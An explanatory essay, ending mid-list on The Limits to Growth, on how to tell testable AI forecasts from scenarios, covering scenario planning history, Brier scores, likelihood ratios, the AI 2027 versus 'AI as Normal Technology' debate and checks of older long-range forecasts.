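# Long-run AI scenarios as testable predictions and as guides to attention

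## What a scenario claims, and what a forecast claims

People often write about the long-run future of artificial intelligence (AI) by telling a story that starts in the present and runs for years or decades. Some of these stories make claims that anyone can check later. Others describe how things could go wrong without saying when or how likely that is, because their purpose is to tell people what to watch for. A reader who confuses the two may dismiss a useful warning because it "hasn't come true", or may trust a story more than its author intended.

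*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) narrates the arrival of superhuman AI in dated instalments, and readers can now check the early ones against events. In the instalment for late 2025, a fictional company called OpenBrain is building the largest datacentres in the world, and its model Agent-1 takes 4 × 10²⁷ arithmetic operations to train, 200 times as many as OpenAI's GPT-4. *AI 2027* states that its goal is predictive accuracy and that it is not recommending anything.

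Convergence Analysis, a research group working on AI strategy, mentions in passing that AI-made misinformation might erode a society's ability to respond to other threats. This claim describes a mechanism and a harm, but it gives no year, country, probability or level of erosion that would count. If nothing of the kind had happened by 2040, that would not show the claim to be false.

### The terms

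A *scenario* describes a course of future events, whether or not its author presents it as likely. A *forecast* is a claim about the future that has a stated or implied probability and can be scored once the outcome is known. *AI 2027* presents a scenario and also offers it as a forecast. The misinformation story is a *threat narrative*, which describes a mechanism by which a harm could occur but usually gives no date or probability. Convergence Analysis uses "threat model" more narrowly, for pathways to human extinction or to a permanent loss of humanity's prospects.

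Scoring a forecast requires *resolution criteria*, the written rule for deciding whether the event has happened. *Strategic Foresight* (2021), a Treasurers Roundtable slide deck, illustrates this with a "clairvoyance test", which a question passes if someone who could see the future could answer it without asking what the words mean. "Will I fall in love?" fails the test, but "Will I marry Jane Smith by this time next year?" passes. *AI 2027* makes both kinds of claim. It gives a number for Agent-1's training run, but says only that the AI assistants of mid-2025 "struggle to get widespread usage".

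A *conditional forecast* gives a probability for one event on the assumption that another has occurred. Readers tend to forget the assumption. In a discussion printed in *Toward the Year 2000* (1967), the oceanographer Roger Revelle recalled a projection from 1935 that the United States would have 165 million people by 1990. The country had already reached 190 million by 1965. The projection's organiser had said that it held only if the low birth rates of the 1930s continued, but according to Revelle everybody took the number and ignored the condition. Birth rates rose, so the condition failed and the projection was strictly neither right nor wrong. Millett (2009), in *Should Probabilities Be Used with Scenarios?*, calls all forecasts conditional, since every one rests on assumptions. That is true, but it matters a good deal whether the author states them.

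An *indicator* is an observable quantity or event that people watch because it should behave differently if a threat narrative is coming true. For the misinformation narrative, a health ministry might track the share of survey respondents who say they would follow an official evacuation order. A *trigger* is a preset level of an indicator at which a planned response begins. For example, the ministry might start routing its warnings through family doctors if the share drops below 60%. The ministry can do this without judging how probable the narrative is.

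### Why scenario planners refused probabilities

Herman Kahn, a strategist at the RAND Corporation, the US Air Force's research organisation, began using scenarios as a planning tool in the 1950s. At the time, the word meant the synopsis of a play or film. According to Millett, Kahn used scenarios to convince the Air Force that different sequences of events leading towards nuclear war could have very different outcomes. He stressed that the scenarios were hypothetical, so he saw no need to assign them probabilities.

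Kahn and his colleague Anthony Wiener defend the method in *The Use of Scenarios*, a Hudson Institute text that Toffler (1972), in *The Futurists*, credits to their 1967 book *The Year 2000*. They write that a scenario draws attention to a wider range of possibilities, forces the analyst to deal with details he could skip in an abstract discussion, and can substitute for case histories when there are too few real ones. A scenario can do all this without being probable. Critics object that a scenario may be so far from reality that it misleads. Kahn and Wiener reply that it is "not used as a predictive device", and that critics can hardly be certain what a still unknown reality will exclude. This is a fair reply, but it also means that no event can count against a scenario. They concede that a scenario may be of little or no help with the possibilities it leaves out.

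Pierre Wack carried the method into business at Royal Dutch/Shell, where he ran the planning department's business environment division from 1971 to 1981. In *Scenarios*, Wack (1985) grants that forecasts are reasonably accurate more often than not, but thinks this is what makes them dangerous. Forecasters usually assume that tomorrow will resemble today, so they do well until a company most needs them. In the summer of 1981, the median of five prominent forecasts had the US economy growing by 2.1% in 1982; it shrank by 1.8%. Wack did not believe that better forecasters would solve this problem. He wanted managers to accept uncertainty and understand the forces at work, and he came to judge a scenario by whether it changed how they saw the world. Harvard Business Review (2013) similarly says that the Shell tradition as a whole was never really about predicting the future.

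Millett reports that Wack kept numbers out of scenarios because they made a story look like a forecast, and Wack thought forecasts had become the opiate of corporate strategy. Later practitioners added other reasons. Once a planner labels one scenario "most likely", executives prepare for that one and neglect the others. A percentage suggests more precision than anyone has. And a team can usually agree that a story is plausible but rarely on how probable it is, so asking for a probability spoils the exercise as a way of getting people to work together.

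Wack did, however, make a confident forecast about one part of the story. In September 1972 his team showed Shell's top management two families of scenarios. In one, the oil supply was disrupted in 1975. In the other, enough oil was found, and Wack included this family largely to show managers what they would have to believe in order to carry on as before. One version required three "miracles": huge finds in every oil province at once, producing countries content to pump as much as consumers wanted, and no emergency that called for spare capacity. Wack describes the disruption family as the most likely outcome, and by 1973 he regarded the disruption itself as "predetermined", just as heavy rain on the upper Ganges means high water downstream some days later. He declined to predict when the disruption would come or how far prices would rise.

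Not everyone in the field accepted the ban on probabilities. Ian Wilson's team at General Electric put intuitive probabilities on its scenarios in the early 1970s, before Wilson adopted Wack's approach. At the Battelle Memorial Institute, planners described a topic by up to 24 factors, gave each factor two to four possible states with starting probabilities, and had a computer adjust these for the influence of each factor on the others. Millett, who worked on these projects, argues that executives never treat all scenarios as equal. He says they favour the ones they find most interesting, often because they would like them to be true, and that a probability makes them defend the choice. He is defending his own method, and his evidence is experience from more than 100 projects rather than a comparison with companies that didn't use probabilities. Still, his point about executives answers the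 main argument for leaving probabilities out, because readers who are given none will probably supply their own.

### Scored forecasting

The psychologist Philip Tetlock, by contrast, studied probability forecasts that come without a story. According to Arc Digital's *Superforecasters in the Cosmic Bazaar*, he spent about twenty years collecting over 28,000 predictions from almost 300 experts, most of whom did only slightly better than chance. From 2011 to 2015 IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, funded a larger test in which five university teams competed to forecast world events. Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues (2019) describe the winning entry, their own Good Judgment Project, in *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments*. Thousands of volunteers made over a million forecasts on more than 500 questions, such as who would be inaugurated as president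 of Russia in 2012. The top 2% in each year, whom the project called superforecasters, stayed accurate in later years, which luck alone would not explain.

Mellers and colleagues insist on numbers in forecasts because verbal estimates mislead. In 1961 President Kennedy asked the joint chiefs of staff about a plan to invade Cuba at the Bay of Pigs. They put the chance of success at roughly 30% and wrote in their report that the plan had "a fair chance". The report's author later said they had expected people to read this as "not too good", but Kennedy allegedly took it to mean better odds.

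The tournaments ranked forecasters by the *Brier score*, the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower is better. Suppose that someone gives an event a 70% chance:

- if it happens, the score is (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09;
- if it does not happen, the score is (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49.

Answering 50% to every question scores 0.25 each time. Because the gap is squared, exaggerating worsens a forecaster's expected score. If she believes an event is 70% likely and says so, she can expect 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21 on average. If she says 90% to sound decisive, she can expect 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25, no better than answering 50% every time. Even a good forecaster's 70% predictions should fail three times in ten, so distinguishing skill from luck requires an average over many questions.

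Published scores use two scales. Mellers and colleagues define the score as the sum of the squared gaps over all possible outcomes, which for a yes-or-no question is twice the figures above, although their own worked example gives the squared gap for only one outcome. The Treasurers Roundtable deck reports that the best 2% of forecasters averaged 0.25 in the first year and describes this as significantly better than chance. That makes sense only on the doubled scale, where always forecasting 50% scores 0.5 rather than 0.25.

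A tournament can score only questions that close while it is running, so the IARPA results are evidence about forecasting events months or a few years away. Applying them to AI in the 2040s is a large extrapolation. The questions are also narrow, and no single answer describes the future as a whole. Tetlock came to favour combining forecasts with scenarios. New America's *A Better Crystal Ball* (2020) summarises his article with Peter Scoblic on reconciling scenario planning with probabilistic forecasting. In *Integrated Strategic Forecasting*, Agachi, Pasternak Jørgensen and Hickman have since turned the idea into a procedure in which planners write scenarios, break them down into signals and give forecasters questions about the signals.

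### Predicting, exploring, warning, planning

An author may be doing any of four things with a scenario, and different evidence counts against each.

One purpose of a long-run AI scenario is to predict the future. Kokotajlo and colleagues say they risked being wrong so that people could judge years later who was right. Readers can test such a scenario by comparing it with actual events.

Most of Wack's work at Shell was exploration, which means laying out several futures and asking how a strategy would fare in each. Convergence Analysis combines three guesses about when human-level AI arrives with three about how hard it is to make safe, which gives nine scenarios. It also cites a study by Kilian and colleagues whose 14 parameters allow 15,116,544 combinations, too many to be read as predictions. An exploration fails when it omits a future that mattered, or when its readers would have made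 the same decisions without it.

An author who gives a warning may hope to be wrong. In the 1967 discussion, Fred Iklé, a student of nuclear strategy, gave the example of someone who predicts a population explosion and works to prevent it. If the work succeeds, a scorer who looks only at the outcome will count the warning as a mistake. It is more useful to ask whether the mechanism behind the warning is real and whether anyone could see it starting.

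The last use of a scenario is to propose a plan. The AI Futures Project, the non-profit behind *AI 2027*, followed it in July 2026 with *AI 2040*, a scenario in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, until 2040. The project calls it "a recommendation, not a prediction", and Axios' *First look* (2026) reported it as a proposal. Evidence that the plan would not work or would do harm counts against it, but governments ignoring it does not. Kahn thought the standard should be higher for recommendations, because someone who describes the future and gets it wrong bears less responsibility than someone who recommended a policy.

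A single document can mix these uses. *AI 2040* is a plan, but its story includes a conditional forecast that superintelligence would have come in 2030 if the two governments had not acted. It also makes a claim about politics, since its writers think the plan is plausible enough to aim for. *AI 2027* is a prediction, but it has two endings, at most one of which can happen, and its OpenBrain is a stand-in for whichever company leads. The year in its title was the writers' modal (single most likely) year for human-level AI. Their medians, the dates by which they gave even odds, were somewhat later, so the title does not mean "probably by the end of 2027". *Introducing AI 2027*, a launch post by one of the writers, explains that Kokotajlo's median for the explosive phase of AI progress moved from 2027 to 2028 during the writing. The story kept its dates because 2027 was still his modal year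 and because changing them would have been annoying.

A book can therefore contain both scenarios and forecasts, even if it opens with a disclaimer that it does not predict. Daniel Bell, who chaired the commission whose studies led to *The Year 2000*, said that the aim was to sketch "alternative futures" and not to predict (quoted in American Scientist, 1998). Kahn and Wiener repeat the disclaimer in the book. But they also list 100 technical innovations as "very likely" by the end of the century and a further 25 as less likely, as Muehlhauser (2016) points out in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"*. For the 25 they offer even-money bets, "give or take a factor of five", which means odds between 1:5 and 5:1, or a probability between 17% and 83%. Muehlhauser infers that they gave each of the 100 a probability above 83%. Those 100 items are forecasts that a reader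 in the year 2000 could score, while the scenarios elsewhere in the book remain explorations.

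## How to tell whether a long-run scenario can be tested

Few long-run scenarios are testable, or untestable, from beginning to end, so a reader has to take the claims one at a time and ask four questions about each:

1. Could anyone observe the event? A company that trains a model with more than 10²⁷ operations leaves records of having done so. "AI becomes truly intelligent" describes nothing that anyone could look up.
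2. Does the claim have a date? Without one, its author can always answer that the event is still to come.
3. Who decides whether it has happened, and by what rule?
4. Does a rival view give the event a clearly different probability?

A claim that passes on all four counts is a *testable prediction*.

The rule for deciding whether a scenario has come true can matter more than the date attached to it. In a 2023 survey, AI researchers gave even odds that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2047, but their median date for the full automation of labour, which sounds much the same, was 2116. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND review that language models drafted under human direction, reports these figures. It adds that a prediction platform cannot settle a question about "reaching AGI" (artificial general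 intelligence) until someone narrows it. The narrower target is easier to reach, and that alone probably makes the platforms' dates earlier than the surveys'.

When a prediction has no exact measure, a panel can judge whether it came true. In *Edge Master Class 2015*, Tetlock (2015) describes a proposal by Drazen Prelec of MIT to do this. Nobody has a definition of an "aggressive" Russia, but forecasters can predict whether a panel of Russia experts will say at the end of 2016 that the country has become more aggressive since 2015. The answer depends on the panel's prejudices, but everyone knows in advance who will be judging.

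### Why the rival's probability matters most

*AI 2027*'s claim about Agent-1's training run passes the first three questions once someone settles which real company OpenBrain represents. Testing the claim would still provide little evidence about whether superhuman AI is near, because people who think it is decades away can also expect bigger datacentres.

Suppose a reader is undecided between two views, A and B, and gives each a 50% probability. Some event has a 70% chance under A and a 20% chance under B. If the event happens, her probability for A should rise to 0.7 / (0.7 + 0.2) = 78%. If the event does not happen, her probability for A should fall to 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.8) = 27%. If the chances were instead 60% under A and 55% under B, her probability for A would rise only to 52% or fall only to 47%, so the outcome would barely help her choose between the views.

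The *likelihood ratio* measures how much more probable an observation is under one view than under its rival. In the first case it is 0.7 / 0.2 = 3.5. Multiplying a person's starting odds by this ratio gives their new odds. A sceptic who gave A a 10% chance started with odds of 1 to 9, so after the event her odds are 3.5 to 9, or a 28% chance. She and the undecided reader can agree on how strongly the event favours A even though they still disagree about how probable A is.

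A forecaster can get a very good Brier score on questions that everyone in her field would have answered the same way. Her score is good evidence that she is careful with probabilities, but it is not evidence for her theory of where AI is going.

Preferably, the rival should supply their own number. Tetlock's example was the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, which the columnist Bret Stephens opposed. Tetlock suggested asking how probable certain events would be if Stephens was right about the agreement, and how probable they would be if he was wrong. Ideally, Stephens and his opponents would propose the events themselves and say beforehand how much each one would change their minds. In a more ambitious version, two camps of economists would each write ten or twenty questions that they expected to answer better than the other side. A camp would win clearly if it did better on its opponents'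 questions as well as its own. Tetlock was not optimistic that famous pundits would take part. Their followers already expect them to win, so the best they can plausibly do is keep the reputation they already have.

### What detail costs and what it buys

A scenario with five independent steps, each 80% likely, has a 33% chance (0.8⁵) of coming true in full. With ten such steps, the chance is 11%. Adding detail makes a scenario easier to picture but less likely to happen exactly as described. Scoblic and Tetlock point out in *A Better Crystal Ball* (2020) that people may rate a war with China that starts with a clash in the Taiwan Strait as more likely than a war with China from any cause, even though the second includes the first.

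The steps of a real scenario are seldom independent. If the first step has an 80% chance, and each of the other four has a 95% chance once the earlier ones have happened, the whole scenario has a 65% chance. Multiplying the steps' separate probabilities can therefore underestimate how likely a coherent scenario is, but its author should be able to explain how the steps depend on each other.

Writers of detailed scenarios can fairly reply that detail exposes hidden assumptions. In *AI 2027*, the United States and China set up special economic zones for AI. As dkalish notes in *Existential and/or Normal Technology*, these zones remove some of the obstacles that critics expect to slow the technology's spread. A bare claim that AI will transform the economy within a few years would leave out the possibility that governments might have to remove those obstacles first. A reader who doubts that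 they would do so now knows where she disagrees and can watch for whether the zones appear.

Detail also gives readers more to check. An author who gives five steps 80% each should expect about four of them to happen, whether or not the steps depend on each other. She was badly wrong if only one happens, but four is about as many as she predicted, even though the story as a whole didn't come true. So it makes sense to score the steps separately and give little weight to whether the whole story came true. This defence of detail doesn't cover decorative details, such as the name of a fictional company, because they don't help distinguish between rival views.

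### Movable dates

An author whose scenario is running late can say that only its speed was wrong. The *pace multiplier* is the speed of real progress divided by the speed that the scenario described. Suppose a scenario published in January 2025 has AI taking over most AI research in January 2027, but by January 2026 real progress has only reached the scenario's July 2025 point. The multiplier is 0.5, and at that speed AI would take over most AI research in January 2029. The calculation is useful, but an author who accepts any multiplier, however low, can use it to defend any scenario.

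Forecasters can have good reasons to change a date. When *AI 2027* appeared in April 2025, three of its writers, Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen, had medians of 2028, 2031 and 2031 for what they call strong AGI. *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a statement in Asterisk that they wrote with their best-known critics, gives their medians later that year as 2030, 2035 and 2033. They attribute the change to events and to improvements in their model, and forecasters are supposed to respond to both. Other forecasts have moved earlier. Sarma and colleagues report that the median on Metaculus, a forecasting platform, went from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026. They also mention an older finding, from a limited set of predictions, that forecasters tended to place AGI 15 to 25 years ahead no matter when they were asked. Readers need to keep a record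 of earlier dates to notice when a forecaster who always says "twenty years" has been wrong.

When an author pushes back a scenario's dates by applying a multiplier to its pace, readers can score the first date as it stood and treat the revised one as a new forecast with its own record. They can also ask the author, early on, how low the multiplier would have to go before she abandoned the scenario. And since a multiplier slows every part of a scenario equally, they can check whether a single one fits. If AI systems improve on schedule but businesses adopt them at a third of the expected speed, the scenario is wrong about how the two are related, and changing its dates won't correct that.

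*AI 2027*'s critics say that their own view could remain useful if strong AGI arrived more gradually. Making *AI 2027* much slower would therefore also remove much of what distinguishes it from their view.

### Question clusters

Policymakers want to know whether China will dominate the world in 2050, but the organisers of a forecasting tournament can only ask whether a specific event will happen by, say, next December. Tetlock describes this as a trade-off between rigour and relevance. His remedy is the *question cluster*, a set of near-term questions whose answers each give a little evidence about the long-run question.

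Scoblic and Tetlock use the example of four futures that RAND researchers sketched for China in 2050, from "Triumphant" to "Imploding". To see whether China was heading towards the triumphant one, they would have asked forecasters in 2020 whether China would control Itu Aba, a Taiwanese-held island in the South China Sea, at the end of the year. They would also have asked whether the Chinese economy would grow by more than 10% in 2023, and when China Global Television Network would overtake Voice of America among African audiences. Forecasters give each question a probability and revise it as news comes in. If all the probabilities move towards one scenario, analysts take that scenario more seriously. When questions close, analysts write new ones. They needn't wait for the events themselves, because a rise from 10% to 20% in the chance that China takes the island is already useful information.

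The growth question shows how a cluster of questions can do little to separate rival views. Suppose, for illustration, that growth above 10% had a 5% chance if China was on the triumphant path and a 1% chance if it was stagnating. A forecaster who started at even odds would have moved to 83% for triumph after seeing such growth, but only to 49% after not seeing it. Growth that high was very unlikely on either view, so the large update was unlikely too. A useful question is one where the rival views give very different probabilities and either answer has a fair chance of occurring.

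Many weak questions are a poor substitute for one strong question. It takes about fifteen independent 60%-against-55% events, all going the same way, to match one 70%-against-20% event. Near-term questions about one country or industry are rarely independent, so in practice it would take more. When Tetlock presented the idea in 2015, the political scientist Margaret Levi suggested that each Chinese move might be a response to its own circumstances, so a series of them might not mean that China would act more aggressively on something big. Tetlock agreed, and claimed only that the answers would shift the probabilities one way or the other.

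The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University tried a simplified version on a platform called Foretell. Page, Aiken and Murdick (2020), in *Future Indices*, start from three scenarios for 2025:

- Tense Economic-Security Balance: tensions between the US and China rise and the AI industry booms.
- Domestic & Securitized: tensions rise and the industry declines.
- Virtually Integrated: tensions fall and the industry booms.

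Page and colleagues broke each scenario down into trends that would precede it, and found things to measure for each trend. Foretell's forecasters, mostly graduate students, then predicted the measurements. To score how surprising a prediction was, Page and colleagues divided its distance from a projection of past values by the width of the projection's confidence interval. For 2021, for example, the crowd expected trade between the US and China to be $142 billion below the projection. The interval was $156 billion wide, so the score was 0.9.

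The scores for four measures of tension between the two countries averaged 0.6. This was evidence against Virtually Integrated but could not distinguish between the other two scenarios, since tensions rise in both. Commercial investment in AI research could distinguish between them, but its score was only 0.2. The largest score by far, 5.2, was for remote software jobs in the first year of the pandemic, and it favored Virtually Integrated. A simple average of the scores would have put that scenario first, although Page and colleagues judged the other two more likely. They declined to calculate a total for each scenario because, with so few measures, this would have magnified the errors from choosing and weighting them. Their score also differs from a likelihood ratio because it shows how far a measurement is expected to stray from the past, and a measurement can stray a long way in a direction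 that every scenario predicts.

### *AI 2027* and "AI as Normal Technology"

The critics who joined *AI 2027*'s writers in the Asterisk statement are Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two Princeton computer scientists. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology* came out in the same month as *AI 2027*. They expect AI to change the economy gradually, as electricity and the internet did, and people to outperform the best AI systems in many jobs for at least another half century. *AI 2027* describes superhuman AI within a few years, so the two texts seem well suited to being tested against each other.

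In July 2025, Larsen and Kapoor attended a CSET workshop with Nicholas Carlini, an AI researcher who later wrote the first draft of the statement. For two days they looked for a near-term question on which the two sides strongly disagreed, and they were surprised not to find one.

What they agree on runs up to the arrival of "strong AGI", by which they mean AI that can do virtually everything that top humans can do, only faster and more cheaply. Until then, both groups expect roughly the following:

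- AI systems may outscore the best humans on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028.
- At the end of 2029 they may still be unreliable at simple errands, such as booking a flight to Paris on an ordinary website.
- When AI automates one part of AI research, another part becomes the bottleneck, so research speeds up but not dramatically.
- Industries hand work over to AI slowly, as they come to trust it and build what it needs.
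- Strong AGI probably won't arrive before 2029, and at the start of that year the world will look basically as it did in 2025.

The disagreements in Asterisk concern what these developments mean and what comes after them.

| Question | *AI 2027*'s writers | Narayanan and Kapoor |
|---|---|---|
| Do high benchmark scores show that AI can soon do the job? | Only partly, but some benchmarks are important evidence of how near the automation of AI research is | No, because the benchmarks don't measure what the job requires |
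| When will AI stop failing at simple errands? | Plausibly within five years, probably within ten | Probably much later |
| Can a laboratory produce strong AGI? | Current progress points towards it, more likely than not within a decade | No, it needs feedback from the real world, which limits the pace |
| What happens once AI can do AI research? | Progress accelerates dramatically | Other bottlenecks, such as a shortage of real-world data, may hold it back |

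Most of the near-term events that people argue over therefore fail the fourth question. Both groups would have half expected AI systems to reach the top of every current benchmark in 2027, and neither would have trouble explaining why an AI agent booked the wrong flight in 2028.

The early arrival of strong AGI would be strong evidence for *AI 2027* over Narayanan and Kapoor's view, but its absence would be only weak evidence the other way. Suppose, using invented figures, that *AI 2027* gave strong AGI a 30% chance of arriving before 2029 and Narayanan and Kapoor gave it 2%. A reader who began with even odds between the two views would then put 94% on *AI 2027* if it arrived by then and 42% if it didn't. *AI 2027*'s appendix says that its writers' uncertainty increases substantially beyond 2026, so they are least sure of the later part of the scenario, where it departs from Narayanan and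 Kapoor's view.

Narayanan and Kapoor have named one event that would count against their view. They do not think that recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI systems improve themselves, will lead to superintelligence, but they write that "it is more likely that we're wrong if RSI is achieved". Tetlock wanted pundits to make this kind of commitment, although this one lacks a date and a rule for deciding when RSI has been achieved. Both groups said in the statement that they were working on measures to tell their two futures apart before either arrived.

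### RAND's three disagreements

Sarma and colleagues identify three *cruxes* in the overall debate about AGI, concerning capability, diffusion and takeoff. A crux is a question whose answer would move people on opposite sides of a disagreement towards each other.

The capability crux is whether companies can reach AGI by training current kinds of AI system with more computing power and data, or whether they need fundamentally new methods. Higher benchmark scores will not settle it, because both sides expect them. Sarma and colleagues would look at whether models from training runs that cost $10 billion or more do well on unfamiliar tasks, questions of cause and effect, and long problems with many steps. The case for current methods is much stronger if they do, and the case for new methods is much stronger if the models stay brittle despite the extra computing power. It is hard to tell whether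 a model has really generalised or has become very good at filling gaps between examples it has seen, and Sarma and colleagues call designing tests that can tell the difference an unsolved problem.

The diffusion crux is how fast AGI would change the economy once someone had built it. People who expect rapid change point out that ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months. Their opponents answer that signing up is easy and reorganising a company is slow. The measurements so far do not favour either side clearly:

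- Consultants at Boston Consulting Group who used GPT-4 did more and better work on tasks within its range, and substantially worse work on tasks outside it.
- In a 2025 trial by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, experienced programmers took 19% longer when they used AI tools. They believed that the tools had made them 20% faster.
- Danish data showed very little effect on the labour market up to early 2024.

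Slow productivity growth is consistent with both rapid and slow diffusion of AI. Firms that adopt a general-purpose technology spend years on training and reorganisation before the gains appear in the statistics, and with electricity this took decades. People who expect rapid diffusion can therefore predict weak figures now and strong ones later. If both sides give weak figures about the same probability, the likelihood ratio is close to 1, and another year of them should barely change anyone's mind. Proponents of rapid diffusion also argue that today's figures can't show how AGI would spread, since AGI might solve its own adoption problems. That may be true, but it means their claim can't be tested until AGI exists. Sarma and colleagues accept that this crux may not be resolvable step by step.

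The takeoff crux is how fast AI would keep improving after it reached human level at the most important mental tasks. Some researchers expect years of visible progress. Others expect AI to take over AI research and compress years of progress into months or weeks, possibly inside a laboratory where outsiders can't see it. A third group expects shortages of hardware, data or ideas to hold up progress for a decade or more, whether people or AI do the research.

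Experts disagree about how to interpret the most obvious indicator, which is how much AI research AI itself does. In *When AI Builds AI*, a report on a CSET workshop, Newman, Khan and colleagues found that, given the same facts, some experts see AI's growing role in research as a sign that full automation is coming, while others see a mundane extension of existing software tools. The evidence on automation has since grown, and in 2026 the Institute for Progress (IFP) found empirical support for rapid progress towards fully automated AI research. This finding bears on how soon automation will come, but it is weaker evidence about takeoff because, as Sarma and colleagues note, research may need more and more automation just to keep up its present pace. A better test of takeoff would be whether AI systems improve faster as the automated share of the work rises. AI companies hold most of the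 data needed for this test, and they have an interest in the result.

### Claims that nobody can test yet

Claims can lack an early test for very different reasons, so the lack of one does not by itself make a scenario worthless. This applies to the later chapters of *AI 2027*, which may have no early test if the rivals agree about nearly everything until 2029.

Some claims cannot be tested, even in principle. If the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence, nothing that happens in 2030 can show whether *AI 2040* was right about when it would have arrived without the delay. No outcome could contradict the misinformation narrative either. Claims like these can draw attention to a danger, but they should never count towards an author's record as a forecaster.

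Other claims are exact but can't be checked for a long time. The AI researcher Paul Christiano has defined a slow takeoff as one in which the world economy doubles over four years before it first doubles over a single year. Economists could easily check whether this happened, but only afterward. *Long range subjective probability* (2016) mentions a few forecasts that nobody can score until 2097, collected as a supplement to Tetlock's twenty-year study of experts.

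It is uncertain how far to trust such forecasts in the meantime. Scoblic and Tetlock write that even the best forecasters do little better than random guessing on events three to five years away. *Long range subjective probability* is more cautious, reporting that the older study found that accuracy fell as forecasts looked further ahead, but had no data directly on whether forecasting beyond three or five years was futile.

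People may still have to act on a claim before it can be tested. Sarma and colleagues compare AGI to an attack on Taiwan. Defence planners prepare for such an attack without first agreeing on how likely it is. They need only judge that it is plausible, that it would matter and that preparing takes time. If AGI did arrive in the late 2020s, governments would have to make the biggest decisions before the evidence was in. The need to decide early is a good reason to prepare for a scenario, but not to believe it. The scenario's early successes are not a reason to believe it either if rival scenarios predicted the same events.

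The most frustrating claims are those that could be tested now if someone wrote the question down. Before METR ran its trial, programmers could judge whether AI made them faster by their own impressions, which the trial suggests were very unreliable. A trial could also help with the dispute between *AI 2027* and its critics about benchmarks. *AI 2027* takes seriously several benchmarks, including RE-Bench, which sets AI systems research engineering tasks. The trial could compare researchers who use a system that scores high on RE-Bench with researchers who use an older, weaker one, and measure how much more the first group gets done. Beforehand, each side would state how likely it thought a gain of more than, say, 25% was. If one side said 70% and the other 20%, the trial would be worth paying for. If both said 50%, they would already agree on this question.

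## Older scenarios and long-range forecasts compared with what happened

Some of the long-range scenarios written since the 1960s, on inventions, natural resources, oil, climate and nuclear weapons, are now old enough to check. Hardly any came with the probabilities and resolution criteria that a fair test needs, so anyone checking them must first decide what the claims were.

### A hundred innovations for the year 2000

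In *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?*, Albright (2002) asked eight judges with experience in various sciences to rate Kahn and Wiener's 1967 list of 100 "very likely" innovations. Each judge rated every item on a five-point scale, with 1 for a remarkable prediction that had come true, 2 for a good one that had come true, 3 for "not yet", and 4 and 5 for different degrees of wrong. Albright counted an item as accurate if its average rating was 2 or lower, and about 45% of the items met that standard. The best-rated items included satellite broadcasts to home receivers and the widespread use of computers in business. Human hibernation and mining with nuclear explosives were among the worst.

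Kahn and Wiener wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95% of the estimates on the list. Muehlhauser argues that they were hugely overconfident if they meant that at least 90 of the 100 would come true. For comparison, untrained people who say they are 90% sure of an answer to a general-knowledge question are right 70 to 80% of the time. He also finds Kahn and Wiener overconfident even if they meant only that each item had a chance between 65% and 90%.

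It is harder to say whether 45% is a bad result, because nobody polled other experts in 1967 about the same 100 items. Kahn and Wiener did well if well-informed people at the time would have expected 20 of the items to happen, but poorly if they would have expected 60. The judges also disagreed a good deal, especially about vague items such as "new techniques for keeping physically fit".

Albright's judges rated about 80% of the forecasts in computing and communication as correct, but 50% or fewer in each of the other eight fields. He asks whether Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of components on a chip, had made computing easier to predict. Kay (1998) reviews the same forecasts in *The future is not what it used to be* and finds that someone in 1966 who projected past progress forward would have greatly overestimated change in materials, transport and medicines, and underestimated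 it only in electronics. The two findings are compatible, since Kahn and Wiener could name the right computing products and still underestimate how far the technology would advance.

*The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976), an older comparison, found a similar overall figure, with fewer than half of the American predictions it checked having come true or being on the way to doing so. Specialists in the technology did no better than anyone else. Predictions about the effects of a technology were significantly less accurate than predictions about the technology itself.

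### Why so few old forecasts can be scored

Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, looked for a study of many varied forecasts made at least ten years ahead that would show how far a charitable foundation could rely on its own long-range forecasts. He found several studies and commissioned another, but thought it difficult to learn much from any of them.

The first obstacle to checking old forecasts was their wording. A 1972 forecast that the air would contain 380 parts per million of carbon dioxide by 2000 can easily be compared with the actual figure of about 370. A 1964 forecast predicted a central data storage facility "with wide access" between 1971 and 1991. That describes the internet quite well, but the decade in which it came true depends on whether wide access means thousands, millions or billions of people.

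Precise forecasts can be hard to check too. One 1980 forecast was that 400 cities would have more than a million inhabitants by 2000, but the researchers could find counts only for other years and had to estimate the number for 2000. Most forecasters gave no probabilities, or used only words like "likely". Few studies compared the forecasts with a simple method, such as extending the past trend, so a high score might only mean that the questions were easy. As far as Muehlhauser could tell, nobody connected with the best-known forecasting exercises ever checked the results, which suggests that the forecasters had little reason to try hard.

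These gaps also mean that lists of famous successes and failures prove very little, since supporters and sceptics of long-range forecasting can each compile an accurate list that favours their view.

### *The Limits to Growth*

*The Limits to Growth* (1972) presented the results of World3, a computer model that a team at MIT built to study how population, industry, food, services, natural resources and pollution affect one another. The team ran it under twelve sets of assumptions. In the "business as usual" run, as resources become scarcer, industry has to spend more of its capital extracting them, which leaves less for food and services. Living standards stop rising around 2020 and fall steeply from about 2030.

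*The Limits to Growth* claimed that growth would end before 2100 unless the world changed course, and its graphs turn downwards only after 2000. Critics have often dismissed the book for wrongly predicting that resources would run out by 1990, but *Update to Limits to Growth* (Herrington, 2021) points out that it made no such prediction.

Graham Turner compared three of the 1972 runs with real data in 2008, 2012 and 2014 and concluded that business as usual matched best. Nebel (2023), in *Recalibration of limits to growth*, notes that this run still came first after 40 years of data. Herrington then repeated the exercise with the 2004 version of the model and data available in 2019, and added a fourth run. Her four runs end very differently:

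- In business as usual, scarce resources cause a collapse.
- In a second version with twice the resources, pollution causes the collapse.
- In "comprehensive technology", the rising cost of technical solutions causes a moderate decline.
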